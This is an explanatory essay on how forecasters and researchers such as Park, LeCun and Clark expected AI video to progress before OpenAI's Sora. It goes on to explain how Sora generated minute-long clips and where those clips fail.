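All-In Predictions (2025), an automated tracker of forecasts made on a podcast, credits the investor David Friedberg with predicting in early 2023 that a 3D film made by AI would find a wide audience in the near term. In the transcript it quotes, he only asks when this will happen. The time frame he gives is for people creating their own AI video games, which he did not expect "for the next 3 or 4 years".

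Our AI World's *Meta brings us a step closer to AI-generated movies* (2023) responded that November to Meta's Emu Video, which made four-second clips. The writer was increasingly convinced that fully AI-generated films and television would be possible "within our lifetimes", and attributed the same view to the film director Joe Russo, though this is only second-hand evidence of what Russo thought. The forecast covers several decades, so it fits almost any date for a one-minute clip.

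Around the end of 2023, Anastasis Germanidis of Runway wrote in *New Tools to Tell New Stories* that he expected "a nontrivial percentage" of the video on the internet to make some use of generative models by the end of 2024. He also expected the models' quality and controllability to keep improving rapidly. Runway sold such a model, so he had an interest in being optimistic, but his prediction was about how widely people would use the tools, not how long their clips would be.

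The last of these statements came on 31 January 2024, two weeks before Sora. In *Why 2023 Was AI Video's Breakout Year*, Justine Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that most products generated three or four seconds of video and that nobody had solved character consistency (Moore, 2024). She thought the field was "still far from" making a short film of Pixar's standard from one prompt, but she gave no date for when it would. She also compared AI video to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Large improvements followed GPT-2 within a few years, so the comparison could support a hopeful forecast as easily as a cautious one.

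In order of date, the forecasts made before Sora's preview are:

| Date made | Forecaster | Event | Horizon | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2019 to Dec 2021 | Metaculus, 74 people | Realistic two-minute video, at least 256 × 256 pixels | Median 29 Jan 2023 | 25% by 18 June 2022; 75% by 31 Dec 2023 |
| May 2022 | *Synthetic Media and The Future of Film* | Near-photorealistic video of any length | "Several years", or within the decade | None |
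| 8 June 2022 | *Synthetic Media and The Future of Film* | Large video model reaches the general public's attention | Last quarter of 2022 | "Could" |
| Feb 2023 | Alexander | Short cartoon to specification | 1 Jan 2028 | 40% |
| Feb 2023 | Alexander | Film equal to big-budget movies | 1 Jan 2028 | 2% |
| 16 June 2023 | z0u | First automated comics and short films | 2024 | "May" |
| By 1 Sept 2023 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | AI-generated film or episode of 20 minutes on a major streaming service | Before 1 Sept 2023 | 1% |
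| Nov 2023 | Our AI World | Fully AI-generated films and television | "Within our lifetimes" | "Increasingly convinced" |
| Around end of 2023 | Germanidis | Nontrivial share of internet video uses generative models | End of 2024 | "Will" |
| 31 Jan 2024 | Moore | Pixar-level short film from one prompt | "Far" | None |
| Just before 15 Feb 2024 | Manifold traders, as reported by Alexander | "Pretty good" full-length film from a prompt | Early 2028 | About 30% |

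### One minute, two minutes and a feature film

If one-minute clips, two-minute clips and feature films differed only in length, a system that could make a longer video could also make a shorter one. The chance of the shorter video by a given date would then be at least as high as the chance of the longer one. The Metaculus crowd's 75% for a two-minute video by the end of 2023 would imply at least 75% for a one-minute video by then. A 30% chance of a feature film by early 2028 would imply at least 30% for a one-minute video by then, though someone who gave that forecast could still be nearly certain of the shorter video.

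Such limits are no substitute for a forecast, and averaging the numbers is even less useful. The midpoint between the Metaculus medians for a two-minute video and an acclaimed feature film is October 2026, but that date is not a forecast for a one-minute clip or any other milestone.

Even the limits hold only if the targets share the same conditions, which they don't. Films consist largely of short shots, and a trader on the Manifold movie market suggested running the video model once for each cut. A system could then produce a whole film without generating two continuous minutes of video. The film would still need a plot, dialogue and actors who look the same in every scene. In what Alexander called the "dumbest possible way" to make a film, GPT-4 would write a plot summary and expand it into a hundred parts, and Sora would turn each part into a minute of video. He conceded that this would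 not yet work, partly because the actors and the style would change from one part to the next.

Writing may be as big an obstacle to AI films as the pictures. One reader of Astral Codex Ten spent several weeks trying to get GPT-4 to produce a decent detective plot and admitted "complete defeat". GPT-4 described events in too little detail for clues and red herrings to connect, and fixing one part created problems elsewhere. Someone who gave AI films a low probability for this reason could still have been quite confident about one-minute clips.

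Forecasters also disagree about how much harder longer videos are to generate. In a 2025 discussion on Manifold, one trader argued that going from one second of video to two is much harder than going from one hour to two, because a model that can generate an hour of video has already learned most of what it needs about how the world behaves. Another trader noted that the best clips then lasted eight seconds and would have to become about a thousand times longer. If the first trader is right, two-minute video should follow soon after one-minute video, but the gap could be long if errors keep building up with length. Converting a forecast for one length into a forecast for another therefore requires an assumption about how difficulty grows with length.

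Small changes in the required quality also affect forecasts. In September 2024, after Sora, Manifold had two markets on a full-length film by 2028. The Manifold market on a low-quality film stood at 68%, while Alexander's market on a high-quality one stood at 40%. Length and date don't explain the 28-point gap, since they were the same in both markets.

Questions also differ in how much human help they allow. Manifold's *When will the first completely AI-made feature-length movie be released?* limits the prompt to 2,048 characters and excludes any film in which a person stitches the shots together or chooses the best one. Manifold's *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book* accepts the whole text of a book as input and allows objects to change between shots, as long as most people in a Twitter poll find the film somewhat entertaining. The Manifold market on animal movement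 requires only a five-second clip, which its makers may pick from many attempts. A forecaster could reasonably give very different answers to these questions while holding the same view of the technology.

### Too few numbers for a consensus

The table has only four probabilities from between Make-A-Video's announcement in September 2022 and Sora's preview: Alexander's 40% and 2%, the RAND crowd's 1% and the Manifold traders' 30%. Three are for films or episodes, and the other is for a cartoon of no stated length. None is for a realistic one-minute or two-minute clip, and the only forecast that gives a probability for one was complete before Make-A-Video was announced.

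The forecasts also don't show what experts thought. The forecasters volunteered on forecasting sites or wrote blogs, and none of the numbers comes from a survey of researchers who built video models. We can infer little about what engineers at Google or Meta expected from the median of 74 Metaculus users. Manifold's price is even harder to treat as a shared opinion if one trader's departure could move it so far.

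No numerical forecast supports the claim that there was a consensus that minute-long video was years away. The opposite claim, that forecasters anticipated Sora, rests on one unresolved question whose title doesn't mention a prompt. Most of the evidence for what people in the field expected comes from their interviews, talks and posts.

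## What researchers said in words, and their reasons

Jeong Joon Park, a computer scientist who works on generating three-dimensional scenes, is the clearest example of a researcher whose expectations Sora overturned. In July 2023 Scientific American reported his view that photorealistic AI video made from scratch was "not even close", and after the preview he told the magazine that Sora had completely exceeded his expectations. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is harder to classify. He had argued in detail against models that predict the pixels of a video, and he defended that argument after Sora. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had written in October 2022 that clips would get longer.

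### Park's forecast and retraction

Lauren Leffer quoted Park in Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Actors?* on 25 July 2023, while the Hollywood actors' union was on strike. Most of the article is about digital doubles, which studios make by photographing an actor from many angles, building a three-dimensional model from the pictures and animating it. Generative AI had begun to speed up parts of this work. Park, then at Stanford and about to join the University of Michigan, explained the difference between adjusting such a double and replacing the actor's performance entirely.

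Leffer wrote that no generative model could yet produce "a complete, photorealistic, moving scene from scratch", and that Park considered the technology not even close. She was paraphrasing him, and her only direct quotation from him is "there needs to be a major leap in the intelligence that we're developing". She also wrote, without attributing the point to Park, that realistic still images are much easier to make than video meant to represent three-dimensional space.

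After the preview, Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* summarised his forecast in slightly different words:

| | Article of July 2023 | Summary after Sora |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "from scratch" | "from text alone" |
| Distance | "not even close" | "far-off" |
| What it would take | "a major leap in the intelligence that we're developing" | "a major technological leap" |

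"Not even close" describes the technology in July 2023, and it was fair to tools that made four-second clips. "Far-off" is more clearly about the future. The change in the last row matters most, because Park said after the preview that Sora's algorithm was "almost identical to existing methods" and that OpenAI had scaled it up. If he meant in 2023 that the field needed a new technique, his reason was wrong. But he may have meant that it needed a much more capable model, however anyone obtained it, in which case Sora may have been the leap he was waiting for. The later summary rules out this second reading.

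Park's forecast was still a miss by his own account. "I didn't expect video generators to improve this fast," he said, adding that his colleagues were very surprised too. But the miss was about speed and quality, since neither article reports him predicting anything about a minute of video. He had also been answering a question about actors. Sora's best-known clip shows a woman walking down a city street at night, and Scientific American noted that her necklace is missing in some shots and that her jacket grows longer. The clip comes close to a photorealistic scene made from scratch, but it is far from replacing an actor's performance.

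### LeCun's argument against predicting pixels

LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, had worked on video prediction for about a decade. He described the problem in January 2024 on a panel in Davos, which the World Economic Forum's *The expanding universe of generative models* transcribes. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* contains a fuller version, but that interview appeared on 7 March, three weeks after Sora, so it can explain his reasoning but cannot count as a forecast of Sora. The argument has five premises:

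1. A language model can handle uncertainty because its vocabulary is finite. It cannot know which token comes next, but it can give every token a probability.
2. Video is continuous and high-dimensional, so a model cannot list the possible next frames in the same way.
3. The start of a video has many possible continuations, and most of the detail in them is unpredictable. If a camera pans around a room, a system may predict that there will be a wall, but not which painting hangs on it or what texture the carpet has.
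4. A model that predicts pixels would therefore have to represent a probability distribution over all possible frames, and "we don't really know how to do that properly".
5. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had tried for years, with several kinds of model, and failed.

He concluded that machines will not learn how the world works by predicting pixels.

A rough count illustrates the second premise. A small frame of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If each can take 256 levels, the number of possible frames has more than 470,000 digits, whereas a language model might choose its next token from 50,000 options.

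The third premise is a problem for any model that has to give a single answer. At Davos, LeCun gave the example of a dropped pen. People know that it will fall, but not exactly how. Suppose it is equally likely to land on the left or the right, and a certain pixel will be black (0) in one case and white (1) in the other. If training penalises squared error, a guess of *g* has an average squared error of ½*g*² + ½(1 − *g*)². This is 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1, but only 0.25 for a guess of 0.5, so the model learns to make the pixel grey. Across a whole frame, this produces a blur that matches neither outcome.

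LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Encoders turn a complete input and a damaged copy into two lists of numbers, and a predictor is trained to predict the complete input's list from the damaged copy's. The encoders can discard unpredictable details. In a video of trees on a windy day, for example, they can record that the leaves are moving but not where each leaf goes. Meta's version for video, V-JEPA, came out at almost the same time as Sora. During training, the researchers hide the same region in each of about 16 frames, and the model predicts a representation of the full video.

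### What LeCun meant by failure

LeCun called the earlier attempts "a complete failure". His interviewer asked whether the problem was forming a good summary of an image or keeping the images in a video consistent with each other. LeCun answered that training a system to reconstruct damaged images does not teach it good representations. The same network recognises things much better when researchers train it on labelled pictures. So he meant that the systems were poor at recognition, and a model could fail in this way and still make attractive video.

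He discussed the same subject at Davos, where he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about 20 megabytes a second pass through the optic nerve, or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes in total. The largest language models train on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, a fiftieth as much. Video could fill this gap, since people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every half hour. "The question is, how do we get machines to learn from video?" he said. "We don't know."

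LeCun's own company had already generated video with Make-A-Video and Emu Video, so he could hardly have meant that nobody could do it at all. But he also told the panel that prediction in pixel space had failed because it was "just too complicated", and a listener might have inferred that such models would never get much better. He said the breakthroughs he thought necessary might come in the next year, or in three, five or ten, so he gave no date by which anyone could check this.

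### Whether the argument applies to making clips

LeCun's premises are weaker than they look as an argument that AI could not generate good long clips. The number of possible frames is enormous, but so is the number of possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 1,000-token texts has about 4,700 digits. Language models can still generate text because they choose one token at a time instead of listing whole texts. Video models can also break up their task. Phenaki, for example, used a fixed list of codes, which gave it the kind of finite vocabulary that LeCun's first premise requires.

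Diffusion models avoid the difficulty in another way, because different starting noise leads to a different video. One sample could show a room with a seascape on the wall, and another a room with a portrait. The model only has to produce one believable room, without calculating the probability of every possible room or predicting which painting hangs in a real one. A robot that plans its movements has a harder task, because it has to predict what is likely to happen in the room it is in. The fourth premise may therefore hold for planning but not for generating clips.

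LeCun's list of failed methods includes two older families of generative model, GANs and VAEs, along with plain neural networks and several kinds of autoencoder. He doesn't list diffusion, the method behind Imagen Video and Sora. A decade of failures was good evidence about the methods people had tried, at the scale they had tried them. It could reasonably make him doubt the next attempt, but it wasn't much evidence about diffusion.

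Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that if he had accepted LeCun's reasoning three years earlier, he would not have predicted that models producing one token at a time would work so well. LeCun replied that their success made sense to him because it showed the power of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by filling in missing parts of its data. He had promoted that idea for years. But LeCun had already been too pessimistic once about where prediction would work. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation that the journal Daedalus published in 2026, he admits that he had not expected the success to come mainly in language. He had spent at least ten years on temporal prediction for video, and found it surprising that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text".

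### The summit in Dubai and the reply to Sora

On 13 February 2024, two days before the preview, LeCun spoke twice at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. The programme lists a twenty-minute plenary, *Will AI Lead Us to Our End?* (2024), and a half-hour session later that morning, *A Conversation with Yann LeCun AI* (2024). According to Gulf Today's *AI will not replace humans any time soon* (2024), he told the plenary that AI's cognitive abilities were still below those of cats and dogs.

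After the preview, critics also held against him a remark from that week, which they paraphrased as saying that nobody knew how to make video like Sora's. His claim is unclear from the paraphrase. "We do not know how to do this" could refer to generating realistic clips, which OpenAI showed it could do within days. It could also refer to training a machine to understand the world by predicting video, as it had at Davos four weeks earlier, and good-looking clips would not refute that claim. The Davos transcript is a better basis for judging him because it includes the questions he was answering.

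LeCun disputed OpenAI's claim that work like Sora's would lead to "general purpose simulators of the physical world", replying that realistic clips do not show that a system understands the physical world. In a post that Futurism's *Sora Not Sorry* quotes, he called "modeling the world for action by generating pixels" wasteful and doomed to failure, and compared it to "analysis by synthesis", a largely abandoned approach in which a system recognises something by trying to generate a copy of it. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead* quotes him similarly calling pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" for anyone who wants a world model for recognition or planning.

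These statements are about acting, recognising and planning, and Sora's clips tested none of these abilities. LeCun's reply is consistent with what he said at Davos and is a reasonable answer to OpenAI. If he said in Dubai that nobody knew how to generate such clips, the reply does not defend that claim, because a system might generate a scene without understanding it. He also continued to state his premises more broadly than his conclusion needs. The Decoder summarises him as believing that generative models for sensory inputs will fail because the uncertainty is too hard to handle. Sora is strong evidence against that belief unless it is limited to planning.

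Later research bears only on the narrower claim. The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right about* describes a study by LeCun and others in which a model learned some basic physics by watching video, without generating any pixels. This supports his preferred method but doesn't show how long or realistic a generated clip can be. LeCun did not change his position on understanding. In slides for a talk at Harvard on 28 March 2024, LeCun (2024) listed the weaknesses of current AI and wrote that machines "do not learn how the world works" as animals and humans do. In 2026, after leaving Meta to co-found AMI Labs, he still argued that language models are useless for signals such as video from industrial sensors, as French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports.

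### Clark's case for longer clips

Clark reviewed Make-A-Video within days of its announcement, in *Import AI 304*, an October 2022 issue of his weekly newsletter. He called the results "really, really impressive" and wrote that researchers only had to "turn the crank" on the size of their datasets and networks to get longer and more diverse clips. He thought people would soon be making their own realities in "increasingly delightful, coherent, and lengthy ways".

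Anyone can turn a crank once the machine exists, so the metaphor implies that the field had made its main discovery and that the rest was engineering. Clark's reason was that Meta had avoided the shortage of captioned clips by using uncaptioned video. The same issue gives other examples of the benefits of scale and of falling costs. Researchers at Tsinghua University had found that a larger network was essential for a model that writes code in several programming languages, and the start-up Mosaic estimated that it could train a model of GPT-3's quality for about $450,000, when the original had cost millions. The *Imagen Video* paper, which came out the same month, directly supported him, since Google's team found clear improvements as it enlarged its first model.

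The strongest evidence against Clark's forecast before February 2024 was that clips from Google's diffusion systems had not become longer between Imagen Video and Lumiere. Someone who looked only at clip length in January 2024 could have concluded that scaling had stopped working. The comparison does not prove this, because both teams were trying to improve other things as well. Clark also did not discuss how much more compute longer clips would need.

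Sora supports Clark's general expectation, since Park and others attributed its quality mainly to scale. It gives less support to his reason, because OpenAI dealt with the shortage by using a model to write captions for its training videos, which was not the method Clark had praised. He also gave no clip length or date, so his words would have fitted a minute-long clip in 2024 or in 2030. His forecast was right about the direction but no more precise than Park's.

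Other researchers were optimistic about AI in general. On the Davos panel with LeCun, Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the transformer and chief executive of the AI company Cohere, expected progress to continue at the same pace or accelerate. "So far, the dumb strategy has worked so well", he said, referring to the use of larger computers and more data. He agreed with LeCun that the current kind of language model would not be enough by itself, but he didn't consider the obstacles insurmountable. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, predicted a revolution in image processing for 2024, meaning that computers would get much better at seeing. The moderator had asked how fast AI would advance, and the discussion of video that followed was about AI learning from it. Gomez's view could support a forecast of better generated clips, but he didn't make one there.

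### Who was surprised

Scientific American spoke to several computer scientists after the preview, including Park. Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University, who was better informed than most because he had developed video generation methods himself, said he was "a bit surprised" by Sora's quality and capabilities. He also called it "a brute-force approach", so he, like Park, was surprised by the results and not by the method. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo said that AI researchers had been dreaming of something like it, which is praise but doesn't indicate when he had expected it. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, was enthusiastic and talked about how the remaining flaws might fade.

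Someone who was "a bit surprised" may still have made a good forecast, since a person who gives an event a 30% chance should be a little surprised when it happens. Park's statement is much stronger. He said that he had not expected such fast improvement and that his colleagues were surprised too. Two named researchers expressing surprise to one magazine are enough to show that some specialists had not expected Sora, but far too few to show what specialists in general had believed.

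The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz made a broader claim in its introduction to the podcast *Beyond Uncanny Valley* (Midha and Ermon, 2024). It wrote that believable AI video had seemed "a distant future to many" at the start of the year and that Sora had "shattered expectations", even among people who build generative AI. The introduction names none of these people and was written to attract listeners. But two weeks before the preview, Moore, at the same firm, had called a Pixar-level short film from one prompt far away, so the feeling was real in at least part of the industry.

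The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed. He thought Sora was technically impressive but not unexpected, because OpenAI had used its familiar recipe of large amounts of data and computing power. He said this after Sora appeared, and such claims are weak evidence unless the speaker can point to an earlier forecast, since most results seem natural in hindsight and there is no penalty for claiming to have expected them. An admission of surprise is more credible, particularly from a specialist like Park, because it hurts the speaker's standing somewhat. Even so, Mowshowitz had reasonable grounds. A month or two after the spaghetti video of March 2023, New Atlas described a new video generator from the chip maker Nvidia that seemed far better than earlier systems, and called the pace of progress "astonishing". Someone following that progress could have expected another large jump without knowing which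 company would make it or how long its clips would be.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, called the quality of the videos "spectacular" in *Sora's Surreal Physics*, published the day after the preview. But he warned that almost nobody outside OpenAI had tried the system and that the company had chosen which videos to show. The same caution applies to reactions of surprise, because people outside the company were responding to a selection of its best work.

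### What "far off" commits a speaker to

A remark such as "far off" is a vague forecast, but it still rules out some dates. People don't call something "not even close" if they think it will probably arrive within seven months. Read cautiously, Park's remark ruled out only the near future, perhaps the next year, and it was wrong if Sora's clips count as the event he had in mind. He did not commit to 2030 or any other date, so it would be unfair to say that he missed by ten years. LeCun's "next year" to "ten years" ruled out nothing, so it cannot be wrong about timing. A follow-up question such as "How likely is this by the end of 2024?" would have made either remark much easier to judge.

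What researchers say also depends on the question they are answering. Leffer was writing for readers who wanted to know whether AI could replace actors, and Park's answer separated a present danger from a distant one. LeCun spoke in Dubai at a plenary titled with the question of whether AI would bring about the end of humanity. He has long argued that it will not, and examples of what machines can't do support that argument. He also led the research on a rival to pixel prediction. Clark wrote a newsletter about advances in AI, so he had reason to choose striking results and dwell on where they might lead. These circumstances don't make the statements insincere, but they help explain why LeCun stressed limits and Clark stressed progress when both were discussing systems that made clips of a few seconds.

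The people building the next video systems knew most about how fast the technology was improving, but their companies seldom let them discuss unreleased work. OpenAI declined to answer most of Scientific American's questions even after it had shown Sora publicly. Public remarks from 2023 therefore overrepresent academics and commentators, who could see only what companies had published.

Mistaken remarks also tend to be repeated more often than correct ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 40 say that good AI video is far off, 60 say that it is close, and it then arrives. If journalists and bloggers repeat half of the mistaken remarks and one in twenty of the correct ones, the public sees 20 mistakes and 3 successes, although most of the researchers were right. Park's forecast became part of a second article because Sora had contradicted it. A researcher who had told a reporter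 in July 2023 that such video was a year away would have made a less dramatic story.

Speakers correct this bias slightly by repeating their own successes, but that introduces another bias. In *Sora still appears to have trouble*, Marcus later quoted his February warning that Sora did not and would not understand physics. One of his examples was a man in a tan shirt who walks behind another man and disappears. A good forecast in Clark's newsletter went almost unnoticed. More than a dozen other web pages, many with identical text, link to the issue and quote his fear that people will lose their grip on a shared reality, but the excerpts beneath the newsletter do not include his sentence about turning the crank.

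## How Sora produced a minute of video

Sora generated up to a minute of video by working on a heavily compressed version of the clip and removing noise from all of it at once. OpenAI described the method in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a short technical report published with the preview on 15 February. Nearly every part of the method had appeared in earlier research. The report omits the model's size, the source of the training videos and the amount of computing power, so the outside experts who credited the improvement to scale had no figures to check their explanation against.

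### From noise to finished frames

The method has four steps:

1. A compression network turns a video into a much smaller block of numbers. It shrinks the video in time as well as in width and height.
2. The system cuts this block into spacetime patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. Patches do the job that tokens do in a language model.
3. A diffusion transformer starts with noisy patches and removes the noise over many steps, following the prompt.
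4. A decoder converts the clean patches back into pixels.

During training, Sora applies the first two steps to real footage. When it generates a new clip, it has no footage to compress, so it fills a grid of patches with random numbers and starts at the third step. A longer grid produces a longer video, and a grid one frame long produces a still image.

OpenAI did not publish how much Sora compresses video. A minute of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second contains almost 4 billion colour values. If, for illustration, each patch covered 16 × 16 pixels over four frames, that minute would have 80 × 45 patches in space and 360 in time, or about 1.3 million in total. That would still be a very long sequence, but the network would have a few thousand times fewer items to process.

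The diffusion transformer in the third step was about a year old. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) had introduced it for still images. William Peebles did the work as an intern at Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, and later co-wrote OpenAI's report. Most earlier diffusion models used a U-Net, a network built mainly from convolutional layers. Peebles and Xie replaced it with a transformer, the attention-based type of network behind large language models. They compressed a 256 × 256 image to a 32 × 32 grid and cut the grid into square patches. With patches of 2 × 2, each image becomes 256 patches.

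The training task is simple to state. Gupta, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Photorealistic Video Generation with Diffusion Models*, give the usual formula for adding noise to a clean value *x*:

noisy value = √γ · *x* + √(1 − γ) · ε

Here ε is a random number and γ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). Suppose one number in a patch is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and ε is −1. The noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866, or about −0.47. Sora receives −0.47, along with the noisy values from the other patches and the prompt, and training pushes its estimate towards 0.8. Because −0.47 alone isn't enough to recover 0.8, Sora has to learn how the parts of a video fit together.

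Denoising the whole clip at once helps with the man in the red coat, whose face Phenaki could lose while he was behind the tree. His face before the tree and his face after it both start as noise and take shape over the same steps. Attention lets each influence the other, so the model has a chance to make them match. In its announcement, OpenAI described this as giving the model "foresight of many frames at a time".

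OpenAI never fully confirmed that it generated the minute-long clips in a single pass. It said in its announcement that Sora can generate "entire videos all at once" or extend videos it has already made, but did not specify which method produced each clip on the page. It also said that all the videos came directly from Sora "without modification", which rules out editing by hand but perhaps not extension by Sora. Scientific American gave 60 seconds as the normal maximum and described extension as a way to go beyond it, so a single pass seems more likely.

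*Sora: A Review on Background, Technology, Limitations, and Opportunities* (2024), an attempt by researchers at Lehigh University and Microsoft Research to reconstruct the system from public information, describes Sora as the first model able to generate up to a minute of video from human instructions. But Phenaki had generated videos longer than two minutes in 2022, so the claim holds only under a stricter standard, such as requiring a single prompt, a single pass or much better image quality.

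### Training on long videos with detailed captions

Earlier teams usually cut and cropped their training videos to one standard size. OpenAI gives four seconds at 256 × 256 pixels as an example. OpenAI trained Sora on videos and images in their original lengths, shapes and resolutions, and the model can generate widescreen 1920 × 1080 video, vertical 1080 × 1920 video and anything in between. Users can also try an idea at a small size before generating it at full resolution with the same model.

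To test how cropping affects composition, OpenAI trained another version of Sora on videos cropped to squares. That version sometimes placed the subject partly out of view, while Sora framed its subjects better. OpenAI showed examples but did not report how often either model framed subjects badly.

For long video, the length of the training clips probably mattered more than their shape. Phenaki had trained on clips of only 1.4 seconds. DeepLearning.AI's article on Sora, *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, reports that the longest training videos were one minute. OpenAI's report gives one minute as the maximum length for generated video but no figure for training. If the article is right, Sora trained on examples as long as the videos it was meant to generate.

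Computers process training data in batches of equal size, so videos of different lengths are awkward to handle. The Lehigh and Microsoft review suggests that OpenAI used a technique from NaViT, a 2023 image-recognition model that packs patches from several pictures into one sequence. A long video might fill a sequence on its own, while several short videos share another. The reviewers are guessing, though OpenAI's report does cite NaViT.

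Captions were the other problem with the data. OpenAI trained a separate model to write highly detailed descriptions and used it to caption every video in the training set, a method it had developed for DALL-E 3. OpenAI reports that detailed captions made the videos follow prompts more closely and improved their overall quality. If a training video shows a man in a red coat but the caption says only "a man walks in a park", the video doesn't help the model link the word "red" to the colour of the coat.

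Users tend to write prompts shorter than the descriptions Sora was trained on, so OpenAI had a GPT language model expand each short prompt into a longer description before it reached Sora. The user still writes a single prompt, but another AI system supplies some of the detail.

### The same prompt with 32 times the compute

OpenAI's main evidence that scale mattered is a comparison of video samples generated with a base amount of training compute, four times that amount and 32 times that amount. All the samples use the same prompt and the same random seed, which fixes the starting noise. OpenAI writes that quality "improves markedly" as compute increases.

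Because the prompt and seed were the same, neither can explain the difference. If OpenAI changed only the amount of training, the comparison also shows that the design was not enough by itself, since a model with patches, a transformer and detailed captions still made poor video with 1/32 of the compute.

The comparison is weak evidence for anything more precise. OpenAI did not state the base amount, so nobody outside the company can calculate what 32 times as much would cost. It also did not score the clips, and it chose which example to publish. A reader can't tell whether the eightfold increase from the second level to the third improved the video as much as the fourfold increase before it, which a forecaster would most like to know. The comparison also doesn't separate sharper pictures from better consistency over a minute.

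It is also unclear how OpenAI spent the extra compute. The report compares samples "as training progresses", which suggests they came from one model at three points in its training. If so, the comparison shows the effect of longer training but gives little evidence about larger networks. Peebles and Xie had found that the two are not interchangeable, because small models trained for longer eventually used compute less efficiently than large models trained for fewer steps.

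Unlike OpenAI's comparison, their study measured how output quality changed with computation. They trained 12 image models, combining four model sizes with three patch sizes. One pass through the network took from 0.3 to 118.6 billion operations, depending on the model. They scored each model with FID, a standard measure of how far generated images differ statistically from real ones (lower is better), and the scores improved steadily as computation increased. Their best model scored 2.27 on a common test, where the previous best for a diffusion model was 3.60. Like OpenAI, they showed samples made from identical noise, but they also published samples that nobody had selected.

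"Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers" tested whether a smaller model could match a larger one by taking more denoising steps. The second-largest model took 1,000 steps and used 80.7 trillion operations per image. The largest took 128 steps and used 15.2 trillion, yet it had a better FID score, 23.7 against 25.9 (lower is better). Extra computation helped much more when it went into the network than when it went into repeating the denoising. These results were public in December 2022, but they concerned still images, and nobody could be sure they would carry over to a minute of video.

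### The Tokyo street clip and other failures

The clip of the woman walking through Tokyo at night lasts a minute. The wet street and her sunglasses reflect the neon signs. Halfway through, the view cuts to her face, although the prompt includes no instruction to cut. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* calls this a "consistent, detailed" close-up.

Besides the missing necklace and the lengthening jacket, Scientific American found that the jacket's lapel fasteners had moved and that the dress had gained a splotchy pattern in the close-up. The magazine also thought the hem of the dress moved too stiffly for fabric and the camera too smoothly. Futurism noticed that the woman's legs swap places at around 16 and 31 seconds.

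The 64-word prompt describes most of the woman's outfit: a black leather jacket, a long red dress, black boots, a black purse, sunglasses and red lipstick. It doesn't mention a necklace, the length of the jacket, its fasteners or any pattern on the dress. Sora could refer to the prompt throughout the clip, which may have helped it keep the jacket black and the dress red. All of the changes to her clothes are in details the prompt leaves out, which Sora had to keep the same without that help. One clip is too little to establish a pattern, though, and her face seems to stay the same after the cut even though the prompt doesn't describe it.

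These faults are minor compared with the melting features in the Will Smith video from eleven months earlier. Many viewers would miss them, and Futurism wondered whether OpenAI had missed the legs. But they are failures of temporal consistency, and they occur in the clip OpenAI put at the top of its page.

The company labelled five other clips with their faults. The wolf pups appear from nowhere, a runner moves in a physically implausible way, a basketball changes shape unnaturally, a plastic chair that archaeologists dig up doesn't stay rigid, and the people and objects at a birthday party interact strangely. OpenAI also warned that Sora might confuse left and right, fail to follow a specified camera movement, or leave a cookie whole after someone bites it.

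Most of these are failures of physics or of following instructions, and a video of a chair that bends could still be long and otherwise consistent. The admission most relevant to length is in the technical report, which mentions "incoherencies that develop in long duration samples". OpenAI doesn't say how often they develop or after how many seconds.

OpenAI's two documents also differ on consistency. In the announcement, OpenAI says it solved the problem of keeping a subject the same when it temporarily goes out of view, but in the technical report, released the same day, it writes that Sora handles such cases "often, though not always". The technical report's description fits the clips better.

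"Often" is hard to interpret without knowing how many clips OpenAI made and discarded. It released a few dozen, and Scientific American wrote that many were likely cherry-picked. Even if only one attempt in ten had succeeded, OpenAI could have produced 40 good clips by generating about 400. The preview is therefore much better evidence of what Sora could do at its best than of what a user would get on the first try.

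### Whether scale explains the result

Park and Salakhutdinov, who both considered Sora's method familiar, agreed that it owed its abilities to huge amounts of data, many billions of parameters and a lot of computing power. The earlier research supports them about the method:

| Part of Sora's method | Earlier example |
|---|---|
| Compressing video in time as well as space | Phenaki (2022); Gupta and colleagues |
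| Diffusion transformer for images | Peebles and Xie |
| Diffusion transformer for video | Gupta and colleagues |
| Training on images and videos together | Imagen Video and Phenaki (2022) |
| Handling pictures of different shapes | NaViT (2023) |
| Detailed machine-written captions | DALL-E 3 (2023) |

The earlier system most similar to Sora is W.A.L.T, which Gupta and colleagues at Stanford, Google and Georgia Tech described in December 2023. It compresses video in space and time, cuts the compressed video into patches and denoises them with a transformer. Its text-to-video samples last 3.6 seconds at 8 frames a second. Two months later, OpenAI showed clips almost 17 times as long. Before the preview, someone who followed the research closely could have known about every item in the table, but not how much OpenAI was spending.

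Gupta and colleagues explain that most teams had stayed with the U-Net because full attention needed too much memory for video. Gupta's team reduced the memory needed by restricting attention to windows. In some layers, a patch draws only on patches in the same frame, and in other layers only on patches in the same part of the picture over time. The team also generated small videos first and enlarged them with two more models.

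OpenAI did not disclose whether Sora takes similar shortcuts. The Lehigh and Microsoft review says that OpenAI probably put all the patches of a long video into one "super long" sequence, despite the computation this requires. It later speculates that Sora is a chain of models, the first of which make little use of attention. The two guesses are hard to reconcile, and they show how little even specialists could infer from OpenAI's report.

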